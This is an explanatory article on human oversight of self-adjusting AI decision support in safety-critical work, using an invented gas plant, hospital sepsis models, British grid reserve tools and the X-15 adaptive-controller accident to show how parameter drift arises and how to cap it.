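# Human Oversight and Accountability for Self-Adjusting AI Decision Support in Safety-Critical Management

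## What a self-adjusting decision support system changes, and who works with it

A decision support system is software that recommends an action to a person, who then decides. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, and Britain's electricity grid operator has commissioned one to recommend how much spare capacity to hold. An adaptive decision support system ("the adviser") also changes some of its own parameters after it enters service. A parameter is any setting that shapes the advice, such as an alert threshold, a weight, an estimated failure rate or a coefficient in a learned model.

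A person still makes the decisions when a decision support system adjusts itself. But users learn how far to rely on the system by working with it, and safety engineers approve it by testing it, so both groups know only the version they used or tested. If its parameters have changed since then, a shift supervisor may be relying on the track record of a somewhat different program.

### The working cycle

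This example uses an invented gas plant and invented numbers. One of the plant's compressors can fail dangerously. The adviser estimates *p*, the chance of such a failure within 24 hours. The cycle runs as follows.

1. Sensors on the compressor supply vibration, temperature and pressure readings, and the maintenance records supply the hours run since the last overhaul.
2. The adviser turns these data into an estimate of *p*.
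3. It compares *p* with the alert threshold, which stands at 0.02. Above that value it recommends a shutdown.
4. The shift supervisor shuts the compressor down or keeps it running.
5. Feedback arrives. It may be an outcome (a maintenance crew opens the machine and finds a cracked impeller, or finds nothing) or simply the supervisor's response to the recommendation.
6. The adviser uses the feedback to alter one or more parameters, and the next readings pass through the altered version.

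Up to step 4, this is ordinary decision support. The feedback in step 5 needs some care because it mixes evidence about the compressor, such as a cracked impeller, with the supervisor's opinion of the compressor, such as a rejected alarm. That opinion may be wrong or influenced by production targets.

Some systems prompt users for feedback instead of waiting for it. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (2026) describes a medical decision support system that runs several models side by side and requests a clinician's input when they disagree. When its developers replayed stored cases in time order, the system requested input in 13.1 per cent of synthetic cases and 39.9 per cent of ovarian cancer cases, where outcome data are sparse and treatment success varies. The amount of human work required can therefore differ considerably between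 fields.

A system's advice can also vary from hour to hour without the system adapting. *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Kalair, 2024) evaluated models that recommend reserve levels for the British grid from wind forecasts, weather and other current data. The recommended reserve changes with the forecast even though the model's parameters stay fixed until it is retrained.

### Where the alert threshold comes from

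Besides estimating *p*, somebody has to choose how high it may go before a shutdown is justified. That choice depends on how harmful an unnecessary shutdown would be compared with failing to shut down when needed.

Let *C_F* be the cost of an unnecessary shutdown, and *C_M* the extra loss from missing a failure, over and above what a timely shutdown would have cost. If the supervisor shuts down, the chance of a mistake is 1 − *p* and the mistake costs *C_F*. If the supervisor runs on, the chance of a mistake is *p* and it costs *C_M*. Shutting down is cheaper on average when

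(1 − *p*) × *C_F* < *p* × *C_M*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *C_F* < *p* × (*C_F* + *C_M*), so the rule is to act when

*p* > *C_F* / (*C_F* + *C_M*)

At the gas plant, *C_F* = 1 and *C_M* = 49, so the threshold is 1/50, or 0.02. When *p* equals the threshold, continuing to run the plant and shutting it down have the same expected loss, 0.98. When *p* = 0.03, the expected loss is 1.47 for continuing to run and 0.97 for shutting down.

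If the system's estimates are accurate, alarms just above the threshold will prove unnecessary about 49 times in 50. The rule should work this way when one missed failure costs as much as 49 needless shutdowns, but it can make a good system seem unreliable to the operators who answer its alarms, especially if they are new to the control room.

By the same formula, a threshold *t* is right only if *C_M* / *C_F* equals (1 − *t*) / *t*, which is 49 at a threshold of 0.02 and 24 at 0.04. Moving the threshold from 0.02 to 0.04, whether in one step or by slow drift, therefore implies that a missed compressor failure is about half as bad as the plant had judged. Vibration data cannot justify that change, because they are evidence about *p*, not *C_M*. The one good reason to move a threshold based on data is to compensate for estimates that are consistently too high or too low. Correcting the estimates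 would achieve the same thing without changing the judgement about *C_M*.

The reasoning above treats *p* as a true probability, but many working systems produce only a score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied a widely used hospital model that scores patients from 0 to 100, and found that a score of 60 did not mean a 60 per cent risk. Under one standard definition of sepsis, a cut-off of 9 caught 82.4 per cent of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 patient encounters to find one true case. They also ran a decision curve analysis, which rates a model at each threshold by subtracting weighted false alarms from true ones. Each false alarm counts for *t* / (1 − *t*) of a true one, the same odds as in the formula above, which comes to 1/49 at the gas plant's threshold.

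The British reserve models express the judgement as an accepted risk of 0.003. They target the 0.997 quantile, meaning enough reserve to cover the need in 99.7 per cent of cases. In Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*, the developers describe this risk appetite as a setting that experts can vary with the situation. People make the judgement about cost, using the model's estimate. The actual risk can still differ from the chosen one. In Kalair's validation, one day-ahead model showed an empirical risk of 0.011, more than three times the target.

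### What can change, and how a change arrives

A change may affect the inputs, the estimates, the threshold or the whole model.

In Kalair's report, adding one data source changed both the savings and the risk of a model that recommends reserve six hours ahead. When the model also received measured solar output, its average saving over a static model rose from 266 to 330 megawatts per settlement period (the half-hour unit of the British electricity market), and the empirical risk rose from 0.006 to 0.007. This was a test of perfect foresight, since measured output isn't available six hours ahead.

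A changed estimate can produce more alarms even when the threshold stays the same. Suppose inspections at the gas plant show that bearings are wearing faster than the original data indicated. The adviser raises its estimated failure rate for bearings of that age, so the same vibration reading now gives a higher *p* and the supervisor sees more alarms.

A system can also adjust its own thresholds. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital where a ward monitor tightens its alert threshold for high-risk surgical patients and loosens it for low-risk ones, to spare nurses needless alarms. The risk class comes from another vendor's system. When that vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, the ward monitor may receive inputs outside the range on which its makers validated it, and its performance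 may drop even though nobody has changed the monitor itself.

Replacing the whole model is the most visible kind of change. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018 based on logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula. In 2022 it released a second version built from many decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Their main measure was the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Across the four health systems, this ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one.

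Wong and colleagues also found that catching 60 per cent of sepsis cases would require a score cut-off of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The meaning of a cut-off therefore depends on the model and the patient population. A hospital that retrained its model but kept the old cut-off could unintentionally change its alarm policy.

Changes also take effect in different ways. In a locked system, parameters change only when people release a new version, and until then the same input always produces the same output. Many providers update a locked system periodically by retraining it, testing the result and releasing it with human approval. In online learning, parameters change during operation, based on incoming data, without a new release.

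Terminology varies. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use "adaptive" for models that change in distinct, versioned steps, and "continually learning" for models that update with each new sample or task. FDA's guidance on planned changes to medical software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version issued August 2025), uses "continuous learning" for any change that software puts into effect automatically.

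The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether planned changes take effect automatically or through human steps, and how often they will happen, from once a year or less to continuously. It also asks whether every device gets the same change or each site gets its own. In one of its hypothetical examples, a program recommends ventilator settings, and the manufacturer retrains it for a particular group of patients and updates it only at the hospitals concerned.

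Whether a system receives periodic updates or learns online depends on whether someone approves each change, regardless of how often it changes. For example, engineers might retrain a model every night and release it every morning after a check, which counts as periodic updating. A health app that refits itself only twice in half a year is learning online if no one approves the result.

### Why let an adviser change at all

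A model fitted to a new compressor becomes less accurate as seals wear, crews replace parts and the composition of the feed gas shifts. Hospital models have the same problem because patients' ages and illnesses change over the years, and so does clinical practice. Burgon and colleagues point out that locking a model prevents untested behaviour but does not guarantee steady performance, because the model's surroundings keep changing.

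They tested this with a program that classifies chest X-rays. Over four successive updates, the mix of images shifted gradually from one source to another. Performance stayed fairly stable in models that could retrain fully. When the researchers froze everything except the final layer, leaving the model little room to adjust, performance gradually fell. The treatment adviser's developers report a similar result from a simulation in which a wave of older, higher-risk patients arrived after 1,000 cases. Their system ran 80 blocks of updates, against 39 to 70 for the rival methods, and maintained treatment quality.

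How well a decision support model performs depends on where it is used as well as when. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models performed worse and much less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own figures. It concluded that hospitals need to tailor the models and their operating points.

Not every model decays, though, and adapting one adds little when conditions are stable. Dutta and colleagues trained a sepsis model on patients from early 2023, followed it for five and a half months in 2024, and detected no drift. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) retrained a different sepsis model five times on increasing amounts of data from one hospital. Sensitivity, the share of true cases caught, rose from 0.723 to between 0.742 and 0.753, while their measure of change in the incoming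 data stayed at zero throughout.

The evidence for decay supports updating the system, but does not yet support updating it without approval. Periodic releases handle slow wear well, and Burgon and colleagues note that they give evaluators clear points at which to test. Online learning is justified only where conditions change faster than people can test and release a new version. At the gas plant, bearing wear over many months is unlikely to justify it, but an abrupt change in feed gas might.

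### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

In practice, most updates are made in batches. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, and according to Afdideh and colleagues such devices are generally locked once on the market. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's medical regulator does not allow adaptive learning while a device is in use. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes, and suggests that manufacturers limit their range.

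Epic's second sepsis model is the largest example here. The company reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using it for real-time prediction. The model is adapted to each site before it is switched on, and the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had each tuned it to their own past patients. Throughout Dutta and colleagues' study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, the model's version, training settings and calibration stayed the same, and clinicians did not see the scores. The system is trained locally and then locked, and its updates come in batches.

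Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, also changes in batches. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a change plan that the FDA had authorised together with the original device. Before release, the retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the first one.

Some health apps do learn while in use, mostly in trials. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes LS4L2, whose algorithm refits itself for each participant two and four months after recruitment, changing the probability of sending that person a notification. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) reports that the team behind MiWaves, another digital health pilot, chose a simple Bayesian model with exact update formulas so that the algorithm could learn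 during the study without manual adjustment. Both cases differ greatly from the gas plant because the software contacts participants directly, with no operator in between, and an ill-timed notification does far less harm than a missed compressor failure.

Power grids and process plants are at an earlier stage. Kalair's report covers a proof of concept whose developers retrained and validated its models in batches. The *Volta programme* of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, lists adaptive input models among its plans for a future control room. For industrial sites, *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a learning system, tested only in simulation, that proposes changes to cyber defences such as monitoring and access rules. A separate layer of fixed checks and human approvals sits between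 proposal and execution. Systems that advise on physical risk and change themselves between releases are thus mostly not yet in use, so organisations have some time to decide who will be in charge of them.

### Who works with the adviser

The provider supplies the system, and the deployer uses it in its own operations. At the gas plant, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the company that runs the plant. The operator, here the shift supervisor, receives the system's recommendations and acts on or rejects them. The parameter owner, here the plant's process safety manager, is a named person with authority to approve, limit or reverse the changes the system makes to itself.

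Both organisations can alter the advice, though the deployer may not realise it is doing so. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer's personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust a recruitment system's scoring weights and lower its cut-off. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. Under EU law, some changes of this kind can turn a deployer into a provider.

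The supervisor and the parameter owner oversee different things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs from overseeing the system as a whole. A radiologist corrects a single output when fixing an error in one patient's AI-written report, while a designer oversees the system by tracking a model's drift over many cases and eventually retraining it.

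At three in the morning, the supervisor has to judge whether the adviser is right about this compressor, with little time and only a reading of *p* = 0.03 and perhaps some reasons for it. The process safety manager uses weeks of alarms, inspection results and parameter changes to judge whether the adviser should keep estimating and alerting as it does now. The supervisor cannot tell from a single alarm that the failure rates behind it changed last week, and the manager gets monthly figures too late to save the compressor that night.

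Explanations help mainly with the supervisor's job. According to NESO, the British control room insisted that any method for recommending reserve explain the levels it suggests. An engineer can then see that a wind forecast is driving tonight's figure. But the explanation may not show that last month's model would have given a different figure from the same forecast.

"Override" therefore covers several acts. The supervisor overrides a recommendation by keeping the compressor running, and the process safety manager overrides a parameter change by restoring the earlier value. Switching the adviser off is also an override, and the plant has to specify in advance who may do it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A supervisor would be in that position if they had to answer for every shutdown at a plant where nobody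 had authority over the threshold.

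## How self-adjustment goes wrong

A self-adjusting adviser can drift away from the version people approved even if its software has no bugs. It may count operators' rejections as proven false alarms, receive no record of the failures it missed, come to treat slow deterioration as normal, or use scores from another system that has changed. Staff can notice each of these problems if they know what to check.

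### Rejections counted as false alarms

At the invented gas plant, the alert threshold starts at 0.02 because the plant judged a missed compressor failure to be 49 times as bad as a needless shutdown. Suppose that, to reduce nuisance alarms, the provider has added a rule that makes the adviser raise the threshold by 5 per cent each time the shift supervisor rejects an alert. After *n* rejections the threshold is 0.02 × 1.05^*n*. The odds formula from the previous section, (1 − *t*) / *t*, gives the cost ratio implied by each threshold.

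| Rejected alerts | Alert threshold | A miss counts as this many needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 49 |
| 5 | 0.0255 | 38 |
| 9 | 0.0310 | 31 |
| 14 | 0.0396 | 24 |

After 14 rejections, the adviser's threshold implies that a missed failure is about 24 times as bad as a needless shutdown. Nobody chose that ratio; the supervisor decided on 14 separate occasions whether to stop a compressor, and the process safety manager, who is the parameter owner, may not have known that those decisions affected the threshold.

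The change starts to matter well before the fourteenth rejection. After nine rejections the threshold is above 0.03, so the supervisor no longer gets an alert at *p* = 0.03, even though a shutdown is still the cheaper choice by the plant's own costs.

The rule raises the threshold by 5 per cent whatever the supervisor's reason, whether a crew inspected the compressor that afternoon or the plant was merely behind on production.

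Even if the compressor then runs without trouble, this gives the adviser very little information. If the estimates are accurate, the chance that 14 alerts at *p* = 0.02 pass without a failure is 0.98^14, or about 75 per cent. If the true risk were half as high, the chance would be 0.99^14, or about 87 per cent. Fourteen nights without a failure are therefore only 1.15 times as likely under the lower risk, which is hardly a reason to change anything.

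The rule is also biased toward raising the threshold. Most alerts at a threshold of 0.02 prove needless, so if the rule treats every needless alert as evidence that the threshold is too low, the threshold will rise even if it was exactly right to begin with. Alerts then become rarer, which slows the rise, but nothing in the rule brings the threshold back down.

The clearest sign is a threshold that moves in only one direction, with changes that correlate with rejections rather than inspection reports. Staff who cannot see the threshold may still notice that alerts are becoming rarer while vibration readings and the condition of the machines stay about the same. They could easily miss the significance, since everyone hoped for fewer alerts.

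### Failures that leave no record

A maintenance crew opens the compressor when an alert has led to a shutdown, but nobody opens it without an alert. The adviser therefore collects outcomes for the cases it flagged and hardly any for the cases it passed.

The plant can use these data to calculate what share of alerts led to a real defect, but not to calculate sensitivity, which requires a count of the defects nobody found. If the threshold rises so that only the most alarming readings produce an alert, a larger share of alerts will be justified, but the system will also miss more defects. An adviser that adjusts itself to increase the share of justified alerts could therefore get worse at its main job, finding defects, while its records show only the improvement.

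Staff will notice if a compressor fails dangerously, but many missed faults are less obvious. Suppose an impeller cracks on Monday and holds until a planned overhaul three weeks later. The compressor didn't fail within 24 hours, so Monday goes into the adviser's data as a day when it was right not to raise an alert. The crew that finds the crack may record it in the maintenance log without anyone connecting it to Monday's readings.

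Shutdowns also hide information, because once the supervisor has stopped the machine, nobody can find out whether it would have failed that day. A crack is good evidence that something was wrong, but it does not show whether *p* was 0.03 or 0.3.

Missing outcomes make the problem with rejections worse. If the supervisor rejects an alert about a real defect and nobody inspects the compressor, the adviser records a false alarm and raises its threshold, so it gives fewer warnings about later defects.

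Some of the systems described earlier avoid this problem. Because Dutta and colleagues kept the sepsis scores from clinicians, the scores could not influence which patients the clinicians examined. Whatever the model advised, Kalair could compare the recommended electricity reserve with the amount needed in every period and see where the risk exceeded its target. A plant whose staff act on a model's advice during operation has neither advantage unless it arranges for one, for example by having crews inspect a few randomly chosen machines that raised no alert.

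Missing outcomes also make it hard to establish how much harm such drift has done. Kalair's validation and the review of Epic's hospital models measured lost accuracy, not injuries or damage, and neither concerned a system that changed itself between releases. An investigator tracing an injury to a changed parameter needs the outcome, the recommendation and the parameter's value at the time, but a site that never records its misses cannot supply the outcome.

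Planned overhauls, routine rounds and breakdowns all reveal faults without the adviser's help. If they account for a growing share of the faults found at the plant, the adviser is probably missing more of them.

### Slow deterioration treated as normal

A monitor may compare each reading with a baseline that it updates from recent readings, instead of with a fixed limit. This is often sensible, because a healthy compressor vibrates differently under different loads. But if the compressor deteriorates slowly enough, the baseline shifts with it, and the monitor may not detect the decline.

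A simple version uses a moving average. Every day, the baseline moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the latest reading. Suppose vibration rises by a steady amount *r* each day. The gap between reading and baseline then grows by *r* a day because of the wear, and shrinks by *a* times its own size because the baseline is catching up. It stops growing when the two are equal, which happens at

gap = *r* / *a*

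From then on, the baseline rises as fast as the vibration does.

In an invented example, *a* is 0.1 and vibration rises by 0.05 millimetres per second each day, so the gap levels off at 0.5 millimetres per second. A monitor that raises an alert only when a reading is 1 millimetre per second above normal will never raise one, even though vibration has risen by 5 millimetres per second after 100 days. If the same increase had come overnight, the monitor would have raised an alert at once. This kind of monitor is good at catching sudden damage but can miss gradual wear entirely.

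Fire engineers have dealt with the same problem in smoke detectors. Dirt can raise a detector's sensor output over time and cause false alarms, so some detectors compensate by becoming less sensitive. According to the trade publication IFSEC Global, a detector that compensates too quickly may respond very poorly to a slowly developing fire. Standards therefore let compensation raise the alarm point to at most 1.6 times its initial value. A similar cap would have stopped the gas plant's threshold before the tenth rejection.

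IFSEC Global also points out that the standards address only contamination that makes a detector too sensitive. Contamination can also make a detector less sensitive to smoke, and compensation should then work in the other direction to avoid missing a fire. The international standard for these detectors (ISO, 2023) has an annex on drift compensation. The technology is far simpler than a learned model, but specialists have still had to work out how much self-adjustment is safe and in which direction.

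Staff can notice absorbed deterioration by watching the adviser's own figure for normal. If it moves steadily in one direction for weeks while the number of alerts stays flat, the machine may be wearing out. They need a fixed reference, such as the readings from the week after the last overhaul, because each day's readings look much like those of the day before.

### An approved update in another system

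Nobody touched the ward monitor in CERRE's hypothetical hospital, yet its alerts changed. The reason lies in how the hospital connected its software. Four systems from different vendors form a chain:

- A pre-operative system estimates each patient's risk of major complications, or of death within 30 days.
- An anaesthesia system suggests how much drug to give, and is more cautious with patients whom the pre-operative system rates as high-risk.
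- The ward monitor watches for deterioration after surgery, with looser alert thresholds for low-risk patients.
- A bed management system uses the ward monitor's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

Each system has passed its own assessment and works acceptably by itself. The vendor of the pre-operative system then recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so in CERRE's view it probably would not count as a substantial modification, the EU's term for a change that requires a new assessment. But a high-risk score now applies to a different group of patients, which can push both the anaesthesia system and the ward monitor outside their tested ranges.

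Suppose the old model overestimated the risk for some people in their eighties, and the update moves one of them from the high-risk class to the low-risk class. The new rating may well be more accurate, but the patient's vital signs now have to deteriorate further before the ward monitor alerts a nurse. The monitor's makers chose its looser threshold for low-risk patients by testing it on people whom the old model had rated low-risk, few of whom were in their eighties. The bed management system may meanwhile treat the patient as a good candidate for early discharge.

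CERRE presents this as a stylised case and reports no real instance of it. It is plausible, though, because a score's meaning depends on the population, as the differing sepsis cut-offs in Michigan and Atlanta showed.

An upstream change usually shows up as a sudden shift on a particular date. The share of patients rated high-risk drops from one week to the next and the number of ward alerts changes at the same time, although the hospital is admitting the same kinds of patients. Nurses may notice the change in alerts but have no reason to connect it with software used before surgery. To make the connection, the ward monitor's parameter owner has to know which systems feed the monitor and when their vendors release updates. The gas plant would face the same difficulty if the maker of its vibration sensors changed how they filter out noise.

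### What the X-15's adaptive controller adjusted

The 1967 loss of an X-15 research aircraft is a well-studied fatal accident involving a self-adjusting system. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only aerospace flight accident to involve the loss of crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The system moved the aircraft's control surfaces directly and made no recommendations for the pilot to accept or reject.

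NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15 rocket planes between 1959 and 1968. A bomber released each one at about 45,000 feet, and the fastest flight reached 6.7 times the speed of sound. The third had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gain. In pitch, for example, the gain was the number of degrees the tail surfaces moved for each degree per second of unwanted rotation.

An aircraft's control surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the gain has to be high. The same gain would make the aircraft unstable as it descends into denser air. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the X-15's MH-96 control system adjusted the gain without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the control system was just beginning to oscillate, then kept the oscillation below a preset size.

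The method depended on that one signal, which other things could imitate or hide. Electrical noise, turbulence and sharp movements of the stick could push the gain down when it should have stayed high. On one flight, noise degraded the controller so badly that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. Large commands could instead saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so that the gain rose past the point of stability. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Counting rejections as false alarms is a similar error, because there too the system adjusts itself in response to a signal that may have another cause.

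The controller also hid problems by automatically compensating for them, including a misaligned engine and shifts in the aircraft's balance. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight. According to NASA's flight research staff, pilots appreciated the help but were somewhat uncomfortable about losing familiar cues. They still considered this aircraft better than the other two for flights out of the atmosphere, and the controller was highly reliable over its 65 flights.

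*Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) examines an earlier near miss, in 1962. On the controller's fourth test flight, Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down while an automatic hold mode opposed his command, and the aircraft strayed far from its planned course. Because the hold mode was an ordinary autopilot function, the incident is better evidence of a pilot and an automatic system working against each other than of adaptation going wrong.

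### The loss of flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight. A pod on the right wingtip carried an experimental probe driven by a commercial motor. The probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and the programme did not require environmental tests for equipment it considered non-critical. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what happened next almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

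| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The bomber releases the X-15 with all systems working normally. |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor begins arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system. |
| 10:31:34 | Adams switches the main attitude instrument to a rarely used precision mode. |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre. It goes beyond the specified angles, and a slow drift to the right begins. |
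| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, which suppress unwanted rotation. |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the steering rockets with a separate stick. |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends. |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into a steep inverted dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive controller begins driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. |
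| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

Adams did not survive. The whole flight had lasted less than five minutes.

Warning lights had come on for the flight computer and the instruments, and Adams reported them. But the main attitude instrument had two modes in which the same display meant different things, and NASA (2015) names its lack of a mode indication as a primary contributing factor. Barshi and colleagues found evidence that, after taking the separate stick, Adams responded to the precision display as if it were in its normal mode. Adams also seems to have forgotten to disengage the adaptive controller, which the procedure required. The workload at that point was extremely high.

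Ground staff saw other signs of trouble. Their incoming data became erratic at 10:31:07, and one controller noticed that the altitude and speed no longer matched the radar. Another told the flight controller that Adams was having a control problem. The flight controller had also acknowledged the warning lights and the loss of the dampers. But the control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, and the messages to Adams stayed reassuring. At 10:33:25, 36 seconds before the first report of a spin, the flight controller said that the aircraft was a little high but in "real good shape". According to NASA's account, ground staff did not pass on the anomalies because they assumed that the pilot had the better view of the situation.

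### Whether adaptation caused the loss

Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's break-up to the loads from the self-adjusting controller's rapid oscillations, but they trace the start of the accident to the untested motor. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. They also think that disengaging the controller would probably have prevented the final oscillations.

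Other NASA accounts also describe several failures acting together. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and simulation, and points to failures in the electrical power, flight controls and instruments, as well as oversights in the design of the pilot's interface. *The X-15 Airplane* (Dana, 1992) says the electrical problem distracted the pilot and may have led to misread displays. Such oscillations were not unique to adaptive control. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports a smaller, lingering oscillation with the X-15's ordinary stability system.

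*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, makes the case against the controller using a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. The simulation represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path and went into a spin, while the controller's gain oscillated. With a modern adaptive controller, designed to remain stable when the control surfaces reach their limits, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. On this view, the problem was the particular method of adaptation, and a better one would have saved the flight.

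That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 80 per cent. Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data and worked from the radio transcript. Their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It also replaced the pilot with an automatic control loop, so it cannot show how much the misread instrument mattered, or what would have happened if ground control had called off the flight. Their later journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more careful and examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

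The NASA reconstructions rest on better evidence, and they cover the people as well as the machine. Both sides agree that the adaptive controller's oscillations prevented recovery at the end. The most reasonable reading is that a series of other failures had already put the aircraft into the dive.

Two problems from the X-15 accident apply fairly directly to AI advisers, even though an adviser cannot physically damage a compressor by shaking it and a shift supervisor usually has more than a few seconds to think. An unrelated fault can corrupt the signal that a system uses to adjust itself, as the arcing motor did. Operators can also misread a display when they do not know which mode or version produced it. NASA notes that the three X-15s had ended up with different instrument panels and slightly different emergency procedures, which were manageable on nearly every flight but confusing when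 something went wrong. Supervisors who move between plants could have the same trouble if each plant's adviser has adapted separately.

The warning signs may also be spread among people who do not share information with each other. At the gas plant, the maintenance crew may know that the bearings are wearing, the supervisor may know that alerts have become rarer, and only the provider may know that the threshold has moved. Finally, Adams took manual control while the adaptive controller was still engaged. A supervisor who rejects a recommendation is in a similar position, because the adviser keeps running and, under the 5 per cent rule, the rejection moves the threshold again.

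## Deciding what the system may change by itself

At the invented gas plant, the 5 per cent rule could almost double the alert threshold because nobody had decided how far the adviser might move it. The provider and the deployer should make that decision together before the adviser starts learning, since the provider knows which parameters exist and the deployer knows what a missed failure would cost. They can work in this order:

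1. List every parameter that shapes the advice.
2. Sort each one as fixed, changeable within a permitted range, or changeable only with approval.
3. Limit the size of each step and the total change.
4. Define the test that every change must pass, and the conditions for going back to the reference version, an unchanged copy of the last version that people tested and approved.

### Listing and sorting the parameters

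The threshold and the model's coefficients are obvious entries. Settings that control the learning, such as the 5 per cent in the plant's rule, are easier to forget, as are settings that belong to somebody else, such as the noise filter in a vibration sensor. CERRE sorts changes to AI systems into four layers that can serve as a checklist: the model, the surrounding system (a new data source, for example), the safeguards, and the organisation, including who monitors the system after release. It counts a changed safety threshold as a change to the safeguards.

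For the gas plant, the sorted list might look like this.

| Parameter | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Costs *C_F* and *C_M* | Fixed | They express the plant's judgement about harm, and sensor data have no bearing on it. |
| Size and trigger of each threshold step | Fixed | An adviser that could change these could loosen its own limits. |
| Failure rates for ageing bearings | Permitted range | Inspections provide direct evidence. |
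| Baseline for normal vibration | Permitted range | It varies with load, but should stay close to the readings taken after the last overhaul. |
| Alert threshold | Permitted range, or approval only | A small change can compensate for estimates that run too high or too low. |
| Coefficients of the learned model | Approval only | A single refit can change every estimate at once. |
| Choice of sensors and filter settings | Approval only | A change alters the meaning of all later readings. |

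A fixed parameter is one the software has no means of changing, so people must release a new version to change it. For a parameter that needs approval, the adviser may calculate and propose a new value, but the value takes effect only when the parameter owner accepts it.

The system should be allowed to adjust a parameter within a set range only if the feedback measures what the parameter describes. Bearing failure rates meet this condition, because a crew that opens a compressor can see whether the bearings have worn. The threshold mostly doesn't, because it follows from the two costs, so a cautious plant would require approval for every threshold change. If the plant instead leaves the provider's rule switched on, because the estimates sometimes run high and engineers need time to correct them, the limits have to restrict a rule that responds to poor evidence.

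Ghanem sorts the cyber defences of an industrial site in a similar way. Backups, basic network separation and account management always stay on, while the depth of logging or the strictness of login checks may vary with the threat. A separate layer checks the learning system's proposals against plant limits, change-control rules and required approvals, and checks whether staff could undo them. If any check fails, the site falls back on a safe action, such as leaving the defences as they are. Ghanem uses a separate layer because training a system to avoid unsafe actions does not physically prevent them. For the same reason, an adviser's limits belong in code that the learning process cannot alter.

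### Why limits must start from the reference version

Suppose the plant's only limit is that no single change may move the threshold by more than 5 per cent. Every step of the provider's rule stays within that limit. The table compares each new threshold with the previous value and with the reference version's 0.02.

| Step | Threshold | Change from previous value | Change from reference version |
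|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.0243 | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.0255 | 5% | 28% |
| 14 | 0.0396 | 5% | 98% |

The third column stays at 5 per cent throughout, so a limit based on it allows the whole drift to 0.0396. A cap of 25 per cent on the total change from the reference version limits the threshold to 0.025. Four steps fit under this cap, since four is the largest whole number *n* for which 1.05^*n* ≤ 1.25. The threshold therefore stops at about 0.0243, where a missed failure counts as about 40 needless shutdowns, compared with 24 at 0.0396.

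The value the cap is measured from matters as much as the percentage. If the plant kept the 25 per cent cap but measured it from the value at the start of each month, the upper limit would rise with the threshold. The threshold could reach 0.0243 in the first month, 0.0295 in the second and 0.0359 in the third, and could pass 0.0396 in the fourth. To prevent this, only a person who has tested the current version should be able to make it the new reference version.

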